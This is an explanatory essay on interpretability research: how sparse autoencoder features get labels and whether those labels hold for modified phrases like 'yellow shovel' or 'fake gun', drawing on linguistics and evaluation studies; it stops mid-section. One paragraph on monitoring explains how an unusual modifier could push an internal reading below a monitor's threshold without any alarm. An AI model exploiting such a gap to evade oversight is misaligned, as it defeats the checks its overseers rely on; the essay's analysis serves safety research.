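# Feature labels in neural networks: do they hold when phrases are modified or combined?

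## Features, labels and the examples behind them

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its behaviour. Much of their work depends on features. A feature is any unit or direction in a network that researchers treat as one quantity and label with a short description, such as "shovel" or "legal clauses". The label usually comes from the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. If nearly all of them mention shovels, researchers call it the shovel feature.

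Once a feature has a label, the label is also applied to inputs that nobody has checked. A feature labeled "shovel" should presumably still fire on "yellow shovel", since, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak write in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), "A shovel should not become less of a shovel because it is yellow". "Toy shovel" is a harder case, because a toy shovel has the shape of the tool but not much of its use. Whether the feature should fire on "no shovel" depends on whether the label refers to the word or the object, which a one-word label doesn't specify. Label transfer is how well a label predicts a feature's activation on such modified or combined phrases, compared with the phrases it came from.

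### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and contributes one number. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active when its number is positive.

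Researchers first tried labeling single neurons, but most turned out to be poor candidates. Many fire on several unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers therefore turned to directions, which are fixed mixtures of neurons. They read a direction by taking its dot product with the activation, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The reading is high when the activation points the same way as the direction.

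This only makes sense if networks store meaning in directions, and the name for that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form an activation $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, the weight $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. A concept is the thing in the world or in language that a label names. The best-known example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

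Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from concept strengths to activation is linear, and that the strengths themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require "yellow shovel" to be the yellow arrow plus the shovel arrow, with the shovel part unchanged. A network could satisfy the equation perfectly and still compute a lower shovel strength for "yellow shovel" than for "shovel". Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

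### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers do not know the concept directions in advance and have to find them. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

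The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures the activation along one direction, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result, and the function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The second line is the decoder. It sums the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its entry in $f(x)$, to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. A latent is one entry of $f(x)$ together with its encoder row and decoder column. Both neurons and latents count as features here.

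Training usually minimises both the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and a penalty on the active latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore missing from the reconstructions, and labels on the latents could not describe it.

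A latent is active when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. The quantity inside the brackets of the encoder is the pre-activation, and whether it clears a threshold decides whether the latent counts as on. The main variants of the SAE differ largely in how they draw that line:

- ReLU SAEs replace negative pre-activations with zero and keep positive ones.
- JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learn a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent, return zero below it and leave values above it unchanged.
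- TopK SAEs, in the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keep the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and set the rest to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the larger ones.

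Even the plain ReLU version has a threshold, set by its bias. If a latent computes $\max(m\,r + b,\, 0)$ from a reading $r$, it fires only when $r$ exceeds $-b/m$, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. The ReLU also measures the latent's strength from that point, so a threshold high enough to block false alarms makes the latent understate concepts that are present. JumpReLU separates the threshold from the point where strength is measured.

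These design choices affect how an SAE represents modified phrases. Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so if "yellow" switches on a new latent, another has to switch off. The Matryoshka design addresses a different side effect, which comes from rewarding sparsity in training. This favors a single latent for "red triangle" over separate latents for "red" and "triangle", and specific latents can also activate in place of a general one on some inputs (absorption).

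The latents themselves may not correspond to anything stable in the model, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most optimistic answer so far. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which at most $K$ concepts are present in any input. They prove that the underlying dictionary is essentially unique, in the sense that any smaller dictionary that fits exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ concepts. They also tested the theory's prediction that larger SAEs keep the most common entries of smaller ones, using two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in all five larger sizes,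 up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% had matches across pairs of SAEs trained on different data.

This is good evidence that many latents reflect regularities in the model rather than accidents of a training run. But it doesn't answer the shovel question, because the matches are between SAEs rather than between phrases.

### Three directions in a plane

A network with a few thousand dimensions has far more than a few thousand concepts to represent. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that the reading of one feature changes when other features that overlap with it are active.

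The smallest interesting case has three concepts in a plane. Elhage and colleagues explain that if the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The directions then have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. A reader for concept 1 is a unit that computes the dot product of its input with direction 1 and fires if the result is above 0.6.

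| Concepts present | Reading for concept 1 | Does the reader fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | no |

In the third row, concept 1 is present at full strength, but its reader does not fire. By symmetry, a reader for concept 2 with the same threshold does not fire either. Testing concepts one at a time would not reveal the problem, because any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies all of those cases correctly.

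Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let the pair pass. But in a real model, a latent's pre-activation is often a little above zero when its concept is absent, so a low threshold produces false positives. In the last row, the three arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so lowering the threshold would not help.

According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, training can produce an arrangement with this flaw because the flaw does almost no harm as long as concepts occur one at a time. When concept 2 occurs alone, it pushes the reading for concept 1 below zero, and a ReLU removes negative values. Interference causes errors only when concepts occur together, and when each concept is rare, combinations are rarer still. In the extreme case, two concepts are stored in a single dimension as exact opposites, so the model cannot represent both at once. In the same experiments, concepts that never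 occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, while concepts that often occurred together tended to sit at right angles. If large models behave similarly, interference should be worst for pairs of concepts that seldom appeared together in the training text.

Elhage and colleagues worked with tiny networks on synthetic data and say it is very unclear what carries over to larger networks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions will typically overlap by much less than 0.5. But when a token has hundreds of active latents, their small overlaps can add up.

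### How a feature gets its label

People cannot label millions of latents by hand. The standard solution dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented a three-step method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers later applied the method to SAE latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source version in detail.

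They ran the model and its SAE over a sample of 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One latent fired on phrases like "circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "will return to", and Llama described it as firing on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, they gave a language model the description and new snippets and asked it to pick out those on which the latent was active. The model's success rate is the label's score. They estimated that describing a million latents this way would cost about 200 dollars.

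The label depends on which 40 snippets are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but often failed to cover the rest of the latent's activity, while descriptions based on examples from across all strengths could be too broad to mean much. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their latents with snippets from the top 20 inputs, while *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic labelling, draws 20 examples per latent from across the range of strengths.

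Either way, the label is a generalisation from a biased sample. In the triangle example, sorting inputs by the reading for concept 1 puts "concept 1 alone" at the top. The pair "1 and 2" is missing from the list because the reader does not fire on it. Sampling weaker activations does not fix this, since it still draws only from inputs on which the feature was active. Any failures of the shovel feature on "yellow shovel" are therefore excluded before anyone writes the label. They are also unlikely to appear among the silent snippets in the scoring step, at least when those come from random text, which rarely mentions shovels.

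A label can be wrong because the feature activates where the concept is absent, or because it fails to activate where the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues examined the first problem carefully. For a feature they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", essentially all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. They had more trouble measuring what they call sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label, and which is the issue in the "yellow shovel" example.

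Sometimes a feature responds to a combination of words, but its label names only one of them. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" received a high score, although it wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on every "stop", with or without negation.

Labels are best treated as hypotheses. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. They place labelling in the description step, before any testing. OpenAI reported in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on text unlike the sample, because they describe a correlation and leave out the mechanism that produces it.

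### What people use labels for

One use of labels is to interpret circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task, such as working out who received the drink in a sentence about Mary and John. Feldhus and Kopf describe methods that find circuits made of SAE latents, and readers rely largely on the latents' labels to follow the computation. If the shovel latent does not activate on "yellow shovel", it will look as if the model no longer represents the shovel, even though another latent may be representing it.

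Labels also guide steering, in which a researcher changes a latent's value and feeds the altered reconstruction back into the model. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) turn up a "cats" latent to push the model's answers towards cats. The researcher has to choose which latent to change, and in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can depend on which examples happen to be drawn. When they drew a different set of examples from the same text, the ten best-scoring latents overlapped with the previous ten no more than about chance would predict on three of the four scoring methods they tested.

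Mistakes could do the most harm in monitoring. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term project of fully reverse-engineering models and towards safety work with a nearer payoff, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Such monitors need not use SAE latents, but any monitor that attaches a name to an internal reading can miss a concept that comes with an unusual modifier. If the modifier pushes the reading below the monitor's threshold, the monitor raises no alarm, and its output looks the same as if the concept were absent.

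## What a modifier should do to a labelled feature

A shovel feature can fail on "yellow shovel" only if there is something it should have done. Part of that standard is easy to write down. Take a feature with a label, a set $B$ of plain phrases like the ones behind the label, and a set $M$ of phrases that add a modifier or a second noun. For each phrase, the label implies that the feature should be on or off. Let $A_B$ be the share of plain phrases on which the feature does what the label implies, and $A_M$ the same share for the modified ones. Label transfer is the ratio:

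$$T = \frac{A_M}{A_B}$$

A feature that matches its label on 95% of plain phrases and 76% of modified ones has a $T$ of 0.8. A value of 1 means that the label is as accurate on modified phrases as on plain ones. A label no better than a coin toss on either set also scores 1, so $T$ means little without $A_B$. Both sets also need the same balance of phrases that should and should not activate the feature. Otherwise, a feature that is always on could score well because $M$ contains a larger share of phrases that should activate it.

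The trouble lies in the word "implies", because people can take the same label in different ways.

### Three readings of a label

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for an internal component of a model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the thing it represents the content. In these terms a feature is a vehicle, and its label is a guess about the content. A one-word guess leaves at least three possibilities open:

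- On the mention reading, the feature is on whenever the text mentions the concept, whatever the rest of the sentence does with it.
- On the application reading, the feature is on when the concept applies to the thing that the text describes.
- On the typicality reading, the feature measures how much that thing resembles a typical instance, so its strength matters as well as whether it is on.

Williams and colleagues draw a contrast similar to that between mention and application when they ask whether language models represent causal information about real things or only the syntactic and distributional properties of words. Psychologists have long distinguished application from typicality. *Typicality and Compositionality*, by Hampton and Jönsson, notes that robins and ostriches are both indisputably birds, but robins are more typical.

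The examples behind a label like "shovel" rarely show whether the feature tracks mentions of a shovel, the presence of one, or the presence of a typical one. A snippet about digging a trench contains the word and describes a shovel, which is probably an ordinary one. On "There was no shovel in the shed", the feature should fire only if it tracks mentions. "A shovel with a snapped handle" mentions a shovel and, most people would say, describes one, though not a typical one.

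Features need not all follow the same reading. One latent labelled "shovel" might track the word, and another with the same label might track the object. But a researcher has to pick a reading before running the test, because otherwise any result on "no shovel" counts as a success under some interpretation of the label.

### Four kinds of modifier

Linguists have a ready-made list of the ways an adjective can change what a noun covers. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, sets out the standard version. Write $\|\text{shovel}\|$ for the set of all shovels. An intersective adjective picks out the overlap of two sets:

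$$\|\text{yellow shovel}\| = \|\text{yellow}\| \cap \|\text{shovel}\|$$

With a subsective adjective the result still lies inside the noun's set, so $\|\text{skilful surgeon}\| \subseteq \|\text{surgeon}\|$, but there is no general set of skilful things to intersect with. If Francis is a skilful surgeon and also a violinist, it doesn't follow that Francis is a skilful violinist. A privative adjective takes the thing out of the noun's set altogether:

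$$\|\text{fake gun}\| \cap \|\text{gun}\| = \emptyset$$

Negation is not an adjective class, but it has a similar effect, since "no shovel" describes a situation without one.

These definitions suggest the activations below for the feature labelled with the noun. Partee wrote about meanings, not networks, so applying the definitions to networks is an inference.

| Modifier | Example | Mention reading | Application reading | Typicality reading |
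|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | yellow shovel | on | on | on, perhaps weaker |
| Subsective | skilful surgeon | on | on | on, about as strong |
| Privative | fake gun | on | off | weak |
| Negation | no shovel | on | off | off |

Only privative adjectives and negation can distinguish a feature that tracks mention of a word from one that tracks whether the word applies. An experiment with only colour words can show that a feature is unreliable, but not which of the two it tracks. For some adjectives, the application reading gives no prediction. An alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer, so a "murderer" feature could reasonably be active or inactive.

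It is less certain that a "gun" feature should be off for "fake gun", because Partee herself argues that privative adjectives do not exist. Some of her evidence comes from Polish, where a speaker can split an adjective from its noun and put the two at opposite ends of the sentence. This works for intersective and subsective adjectives and for the Polish words for "counterfeit" and "fictitious", but not for "alleged" or "potential". The standard classification doesn't explain that grouping, but it makes sense if "counterfeit" is subsective and listeners first widen the noun's meaning to include imitations. The English question "Is that gun real or fake?" suggests the same thing, since it would be strange if "gun" covered only real guns. She makes a similar point about "stone lion", where people shift from lions to representations of lions so easily that they hardly notice.

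A gun feature that fires on "fake gun" may be responding to the word "gun", or to a broader sense of "gun" that includes fake ones, which human listeners also use. Testing the feature on "no gun" helps to distinguish these, because that phrase implies no gun in either sense. A feature that fires on both phrases is probably responding to the word.

Word order also matters. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at the word "gun" can reflect an earlier "fake" but not a later "that turned out to be plastic". In the second case, the later phrase cannot switch the feature off at "gun", whatever the feature represents.

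### The pet fish argument

Philosophers and psychologists argued over whether meanings survive combination long before anyone labelled a latent. Their dispute was about prototypes, which are mental summaries of what the members of a category are typically like. The argument against identifying concepts with prototypes goes like this:

1. People understand an endless supply of new phrases. They can do so because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine, a principle called compositionality.
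2. Thoughts consist of concepts, so concepts must combine in this way.
3. Prototypes do not. A typical pet fish is a goldfish or a guppy, but typical pets are cats and dogs, and typical fish are cod and trout.
4. Therefore concepts are not prototypes.

The first premise rests on an inference to the best explanation. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language of 10 names and 10 predicates. A speaker could learn its 100 sentences one by one, or learn the 20 words and a rule for combining them. To find out which the speaker did, we can introduce a new name in a single sentence and test whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn concluded from such abilities that a word "must make approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression" that contains it (quoted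 in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025). Perfect label transfer would require roughly the same of a feature.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith gave the third premise its best-known form in 1981. Their target was fuzzy set theory, in which each object $x$ gets a number between 0 and 1 for how well it fits a concept, and a combination such as "pet fish" gets the lower of the two numbers for its parts:

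$$c_{P\&F}(x) = \min\big(c_P(x),\, c_F(x)\big)$$

Under this rule, a guppy can never fit "pet fish" better than it fits both "pet" and "fish", yet it seems to. Smith and Osherson's *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory* (1982) checked such intuitions against ratings. Three groups of 20 people rated how well each of 48 pictures fitted an adjective, a noun or the two together, on a ten-point scale. For phrases like "brown apple", where the adjective counts against the noun, matching pictures averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the phrase. The rule allows the phrase no more than 3.54, the lower of the two single-word ratings. Even for phrases like "sliced apple", where the adjective is neutral, the phrase's rating was 1.40 points above the lower single-word rating. Averaging the two ratings did not predict the phrase's rating either, and taking the higher one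 failed for phrases like "brown apple".

Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, attributed much of the problem to fuzzy logic. They preferred supervaluation theory, which considers every way of making a vague word precise and measures how many of them include the object. Fuzzy logic gives a borderline apple a score of 0.5 for "apple" and also 0.5 for "apple that is not an apple". Supervaluation gives the second phrase zero, because no precise meaning of "apple" lets a thing be both an apple and not an apple. But a version of the brown apple problem remains. Any precise meaning that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so it still can't score higher on the phrase than on the noun. To address this, Kamp and Partee distinguished concepts whose prototype determines membership from concepts for which membership and typicality are independent, so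 that a goldfish can be an atypical fish and still be fully a fish.

Kamp and Partee had hoped that prototypes would be part of a richer compositional theory, with failures only in fairly exotic cases. In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) replied that compositionality fails in the most trivial examples. They thought it "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets" that concepts do not have a statistical structure.

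Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, disputes the second premise instead. He asked 36 people whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, the same people judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". If concepts combined like sets, only activities that were both would qualify. But people accepted 25% of the games they had said were not sports, and 54% of the sports they had said were not games. They left out only 11% of the activities they had put in both categories.

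Hampton's explanation is that people pool the typical attributes of both concepts. Suppose each concept has three attributes and an item needs two of them to be a member. The combination then has six attributes, and an item needs four. An activity with all three sport attributes and one game attribute therefore counts as a sport which is a game, but not as a game. Combining concepts can also remove attributes or add new ones. Pet birds are not cuddly and do not fly south in winter, but they live in cages and some of them talk, which is not true of pets or birds in general.

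The two sides disagree most over when background knowledge enters the interpretation of a phrase. Jönsson and Hampton (2011) describe Fodor's view in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*. On this view, "blue apple" means only a thing that is blue and an apple, and anything further comes from what people know about the world once the phrase is complete. Jönsson and Hampton object that this only postpones the hard part. The disagreement matters for feature labels because, if knowledge enters from the start, there may be no point in the network at which "apple" makes a fixed contribution that a label could describe.

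None of these authors discusses feature labels, so comparing them to prototypes is an inference, though one with some basis. A label summarizes a feature's strongest examples, much as a prototype summarizes the typical members of a category, and goldfish could be missing from the examples behind both a "pet" label and a "fish" label.

Fodor and Lepore's conclusion is about what concepts are, and it doesn't carry over to features. A feature is a direction in a network, no matter which examples someone used to describe it. It could fire on every goldfish even if its label came from examples of cats. The pet fish argument is therefore a reason to distrust the evidence behind a label, but it gives no reason to think that the feature itself combines badly.

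### How people treat modified nouns

Features should perhaps not have to meet a standard that people fail. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults*, tested what happens to a typical property when its noun gains a modifier. They took 40 sentences such as "Ducks have webbed feet" and wrote three further versions of each, with a typical modifier, an atypical one or two atypical ones. They chose the atypical modifiers so that these would have no bearing on the property. People rated how likely each sentence was to be true on a ten-point scale, and nobody saw two versions of the same sentence. Jönsson and Hampton repeated the experiment with 29 students and the same sentences. Both sets of average ratings fall as the modifiers pile up:

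| Subject of "... have webbed feet" | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Quacking ducks | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Baby ducks | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Baby Peruvian ducks | 6.48 | 6.27 |

Connolly and colleagues took this finding, called the modifier effect, as evidence against prototype theories. They held that these theories predict a modified noun will keep every typical property that the modifier doesn't affect. Jönsson and Hampton (2007) argued in *On prototypes as defaults* that leading prototype models make no such prediction. In Hampton's model, an attribute's weight in a combination is the average of its weights in the two parts. An attribute that belongs only to the noun therefore keeps half its weight, unless people regard it as necessary.

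The effect also shrinks when people see the two sentences together. Jönsson and Hampton gave 40 students pairs such as "Ducks have webbed feet" and "Baby ducks have webbed feet" and asked which was more likely to be true. Between 60% and 69% of the answers were "equally likely", depending on the modifier. When the modifier was atypical and students did choose one sentence, they nearly always chose the one without the modifier (95% of the time for a single atypical modifier).

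The students' most common reason, at 45%, was that the shorter sentence made more sense to say, and some added that they could just as well have answered "equally likely". Another 19% relied on knowledge, for example that edible catfish have probably lost their whiskers. Only 14% expressed real uncertainty about the modified noun, by saying, for instance, that Brazil could have black doves. Hampton and colleagues (2011), in *Modifiers and Mutability*, later concluded from six experiments that the effect comes mainly from a general lack of confidence about unfamiliar concepts, and that it supports neither side of the prototype debate.

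How a modifier should affect a feature depends largely on what the label names. The sentences in these experiments presupposed that baby ducks are ducks, so people judged only the claim about their feet. The modifier effect therefore doesn't justify a "duck" feature that fails to activate on "baby ducks", on either the mention or the application reading. But some weakening would match people's judgments for a "webbed feet" feature that responds to ducks in general, or for any feature on the typicality reading.

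How much weakening to allow is harder to settle. A drop from 8.36 to 6.91 on a rating scale does not translate into a percentage of activation. Thresholds add another difficulty, because the same small drop in pre-activation can leave one latent on and turn off another that started closer to its threshold. Researchers should therefore report how much the pre-activation fell as well as whether the latent stayed on.

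In the replication, sentences that people rated higher without a modifier also tended to get higher ratings with an atypical one, with a correlation of about 0.41. If a feature follows typicality as people's ratings do, phrases that activate it more strongly before modification should tend to do so afterwards, even if all of them activate it less.

People are also an imperfect model to copy. In a related experiment that Jönsson and Hampton describe in their 2007 reply, people considered "All strawberries have seeds" more likely than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". That is a logical error, since the first sentence can't be true unless the second is. A feature that reproduced this error would be less useful, even though it would match human judgment more closely. Human ratings of the same phrases are a good baseline for the typicality reading, but the application reading should be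 judged by whether the concept applies.

### Unit tests for concepts

A model may also process "yellow shovel" correctly while its shovel feature is inactive. Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behaviour, which shows in a model's answers, from systematic representations, and argue that researchers have to look inside a model to establish the second. Lovering and Pavlick did so with image networks in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022). They made the link to philosophy themselves, turning several of Fodor's conditions on concepts into four tests that a network can pass or fail.

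Their images fell into 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on other images. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read a concept out of a network's activations, and they removed a concept by deleting the direction that best separated its values.

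Lovering and Pavlick first tested whether networks name classes based on the right visual properties, and the networks got about 98% right. They then made colour a misleading clue by giving 99% of the training images in each class the same colour. The pretrained networks still named 75% of new images correctly when the colours no longer matched, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

The test of types is the closest to label transfer. Lovering and Pavlick trained a layout probe on classes that shared the same shape and outline, then applied it to classes with other shapes or outlines, to see, for example, whether a probe that had learned "vertical" from ovals would recognise vertical rectangles. Accuracy was above 99% on the familiar classes and around 75% on the new ones, which corresponds to a $T$ of roughly 0.76. Accuracy on the new classes improved when the probe was trained on each layout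 with a variety of shapes and outlines. A label written from 40 snippets that all share a context could have the same weakness as the narrowly trained probe, though that is an inference from images to text and from trained probes to features that nobody trained for the purpose.

The networks also largely passed the modularity test. Probes could still mostly read shape and outline after layout was deleted from the activations, though they did somewhat worse when they were trained on few combinations. All the combinations were intersective, however, so the results don't show how networks handle non-intersective phrases such as "skilful surgeon" or "fake gun".

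All five networks failed the test of causality. Deleting the direction from which the probe read layout should have left the classifier that names the class able to get the layout right only a third of the time, by chance. The classifier did far better, so it apparently did not rely on that direction.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "oval", "horizontal" and "horizontal oval" as separate units and use only the last to predict the class. If language models do something similar, a "shovel" latent could transfer perfectly to "yellow shovel" and still have no effect on the model's output about it. They also allow that their deletion method was at fault, since it removes only linear information and they removed only one direction. Removing more directions made the networks worse at everything.

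Lovering and Pavlick trained new classifiers on each layer in turn to look for a causal link spread over several layers. Shapes and layouts could be read from earlier layers than whole classes could, and the overall error rates roughly matched those expected if the network built classes out of their parts. On individual images, though, the probes and the class predictions mostly made different mistakes until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they depend on the same information.

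## Testing a label beyond its strongest examples

Researchers choose a probe's concept before training it, but they label a feature afterwards, based on whichever inputs happened to activate it. A different set of inputs can therefore produce a different label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the labels can differ for single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google.

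They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took BERT's final-layer activation at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. This gave them 768 values, one per neuron. They then picked a neuron, sorted each source's sentences by that neuron's value, and read the top ten from each source.

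The top sentences for neuron 221 from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In those from novels, characters pulled things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one source could have labeled the neuron confidently, but labels based on the three sources would have had nothing in common.

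Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the strongest examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. A shared theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents that theme.

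Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

- Each source fills its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each source.
- Sentences that lie close together in this space tend to be about similar things. If the top ten are neighbours, they share a topic even when no direction tracks that topic.
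- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They looked for common words whose frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's value rose. Within a single source, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four sources, though that is still far more than chance would produce. So most of the trends were real, but they held only for the kind of text in which they were found.

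BERT's sentence-level neurons are very different from the latents of a modern SAE, where the effect may be weaker. The advice to test a label on several datasets still applies. Phrases like "yellow shovel" and "no shovel" can be treated as another dataset, with its own region of activation space, on which the label has never been tested.

### Weaker activations and several labels per feature

Later work has tried to test labels on more of a feature's activations. In most human evaluations, raters see a feature's strongest examples and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this method leaves out weaker activations. The method also can't measure sensitivity, because raters never see inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

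They instead estimated, in image networks, the correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept's presence across all inputs. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for each neuron-label pair. They cut the number of images about thirtyfold by showing raters mostly those likely to affect the result, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Raters made errors about 13% of the time, and a better way of combining their answers cut the cost by another factor of five. Together, these changes reduced the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

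This is an improvement, but it only tests the combinations in the dataset. If the dataset has no yellow shovels, rating every item in it won't show whether the label holds for them.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that allows a feature to have more than one label. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. One neuron that earlier work had suggested might have a single meaning turned out to respond to several unrelated ones. Because PRISM ignores the other 99% of the activation distribution, it gives a fuller picture of what activates a feature strongly, but not of what activates it weakly.

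To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts about it and compared the feature's activations on these with those on 1,000 random texts. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a text about the label activates the feature more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. On neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels for each neuron averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's 2023 method. This comparison slightly favors PRISM because it gets five attempts. The average over all five labels was 0.65.

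No method did well on SAE latents, with scores from 0.43 to 0.62 across the SAEs of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. On GPT-2 Small, only 29% of the latents had a higher mean activation on texts written for their best PRISM label than on random text. One likely reason is that many latents don't activate on new text that fits their label.

### What the usual scores compare

Most researchers score labels with three methods that use a language model as the judge. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds four measures that distinguish different ways a label can fail.

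| Score | What the language model does | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation at every token from the label | predicted and real activations |
| Detection | picks the snippets on which the feature is active | its picks and the real on/off pattern |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | its judgements and the real tokens |
| Clarity | writes new texts that fit the label | activations on those texts and on random natural text |
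| Responsiveness | rates natural snippets for the concept | activations on snippets with and without it |
| Purity | uses the same ratings | how far strong activations are limited to the concept |
| Faithfulness | rates what the model writes when researchers change the feature | how often the concept appears, with and without the change |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $p$ is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it, the score is:

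$$G = |2p - 1|$$

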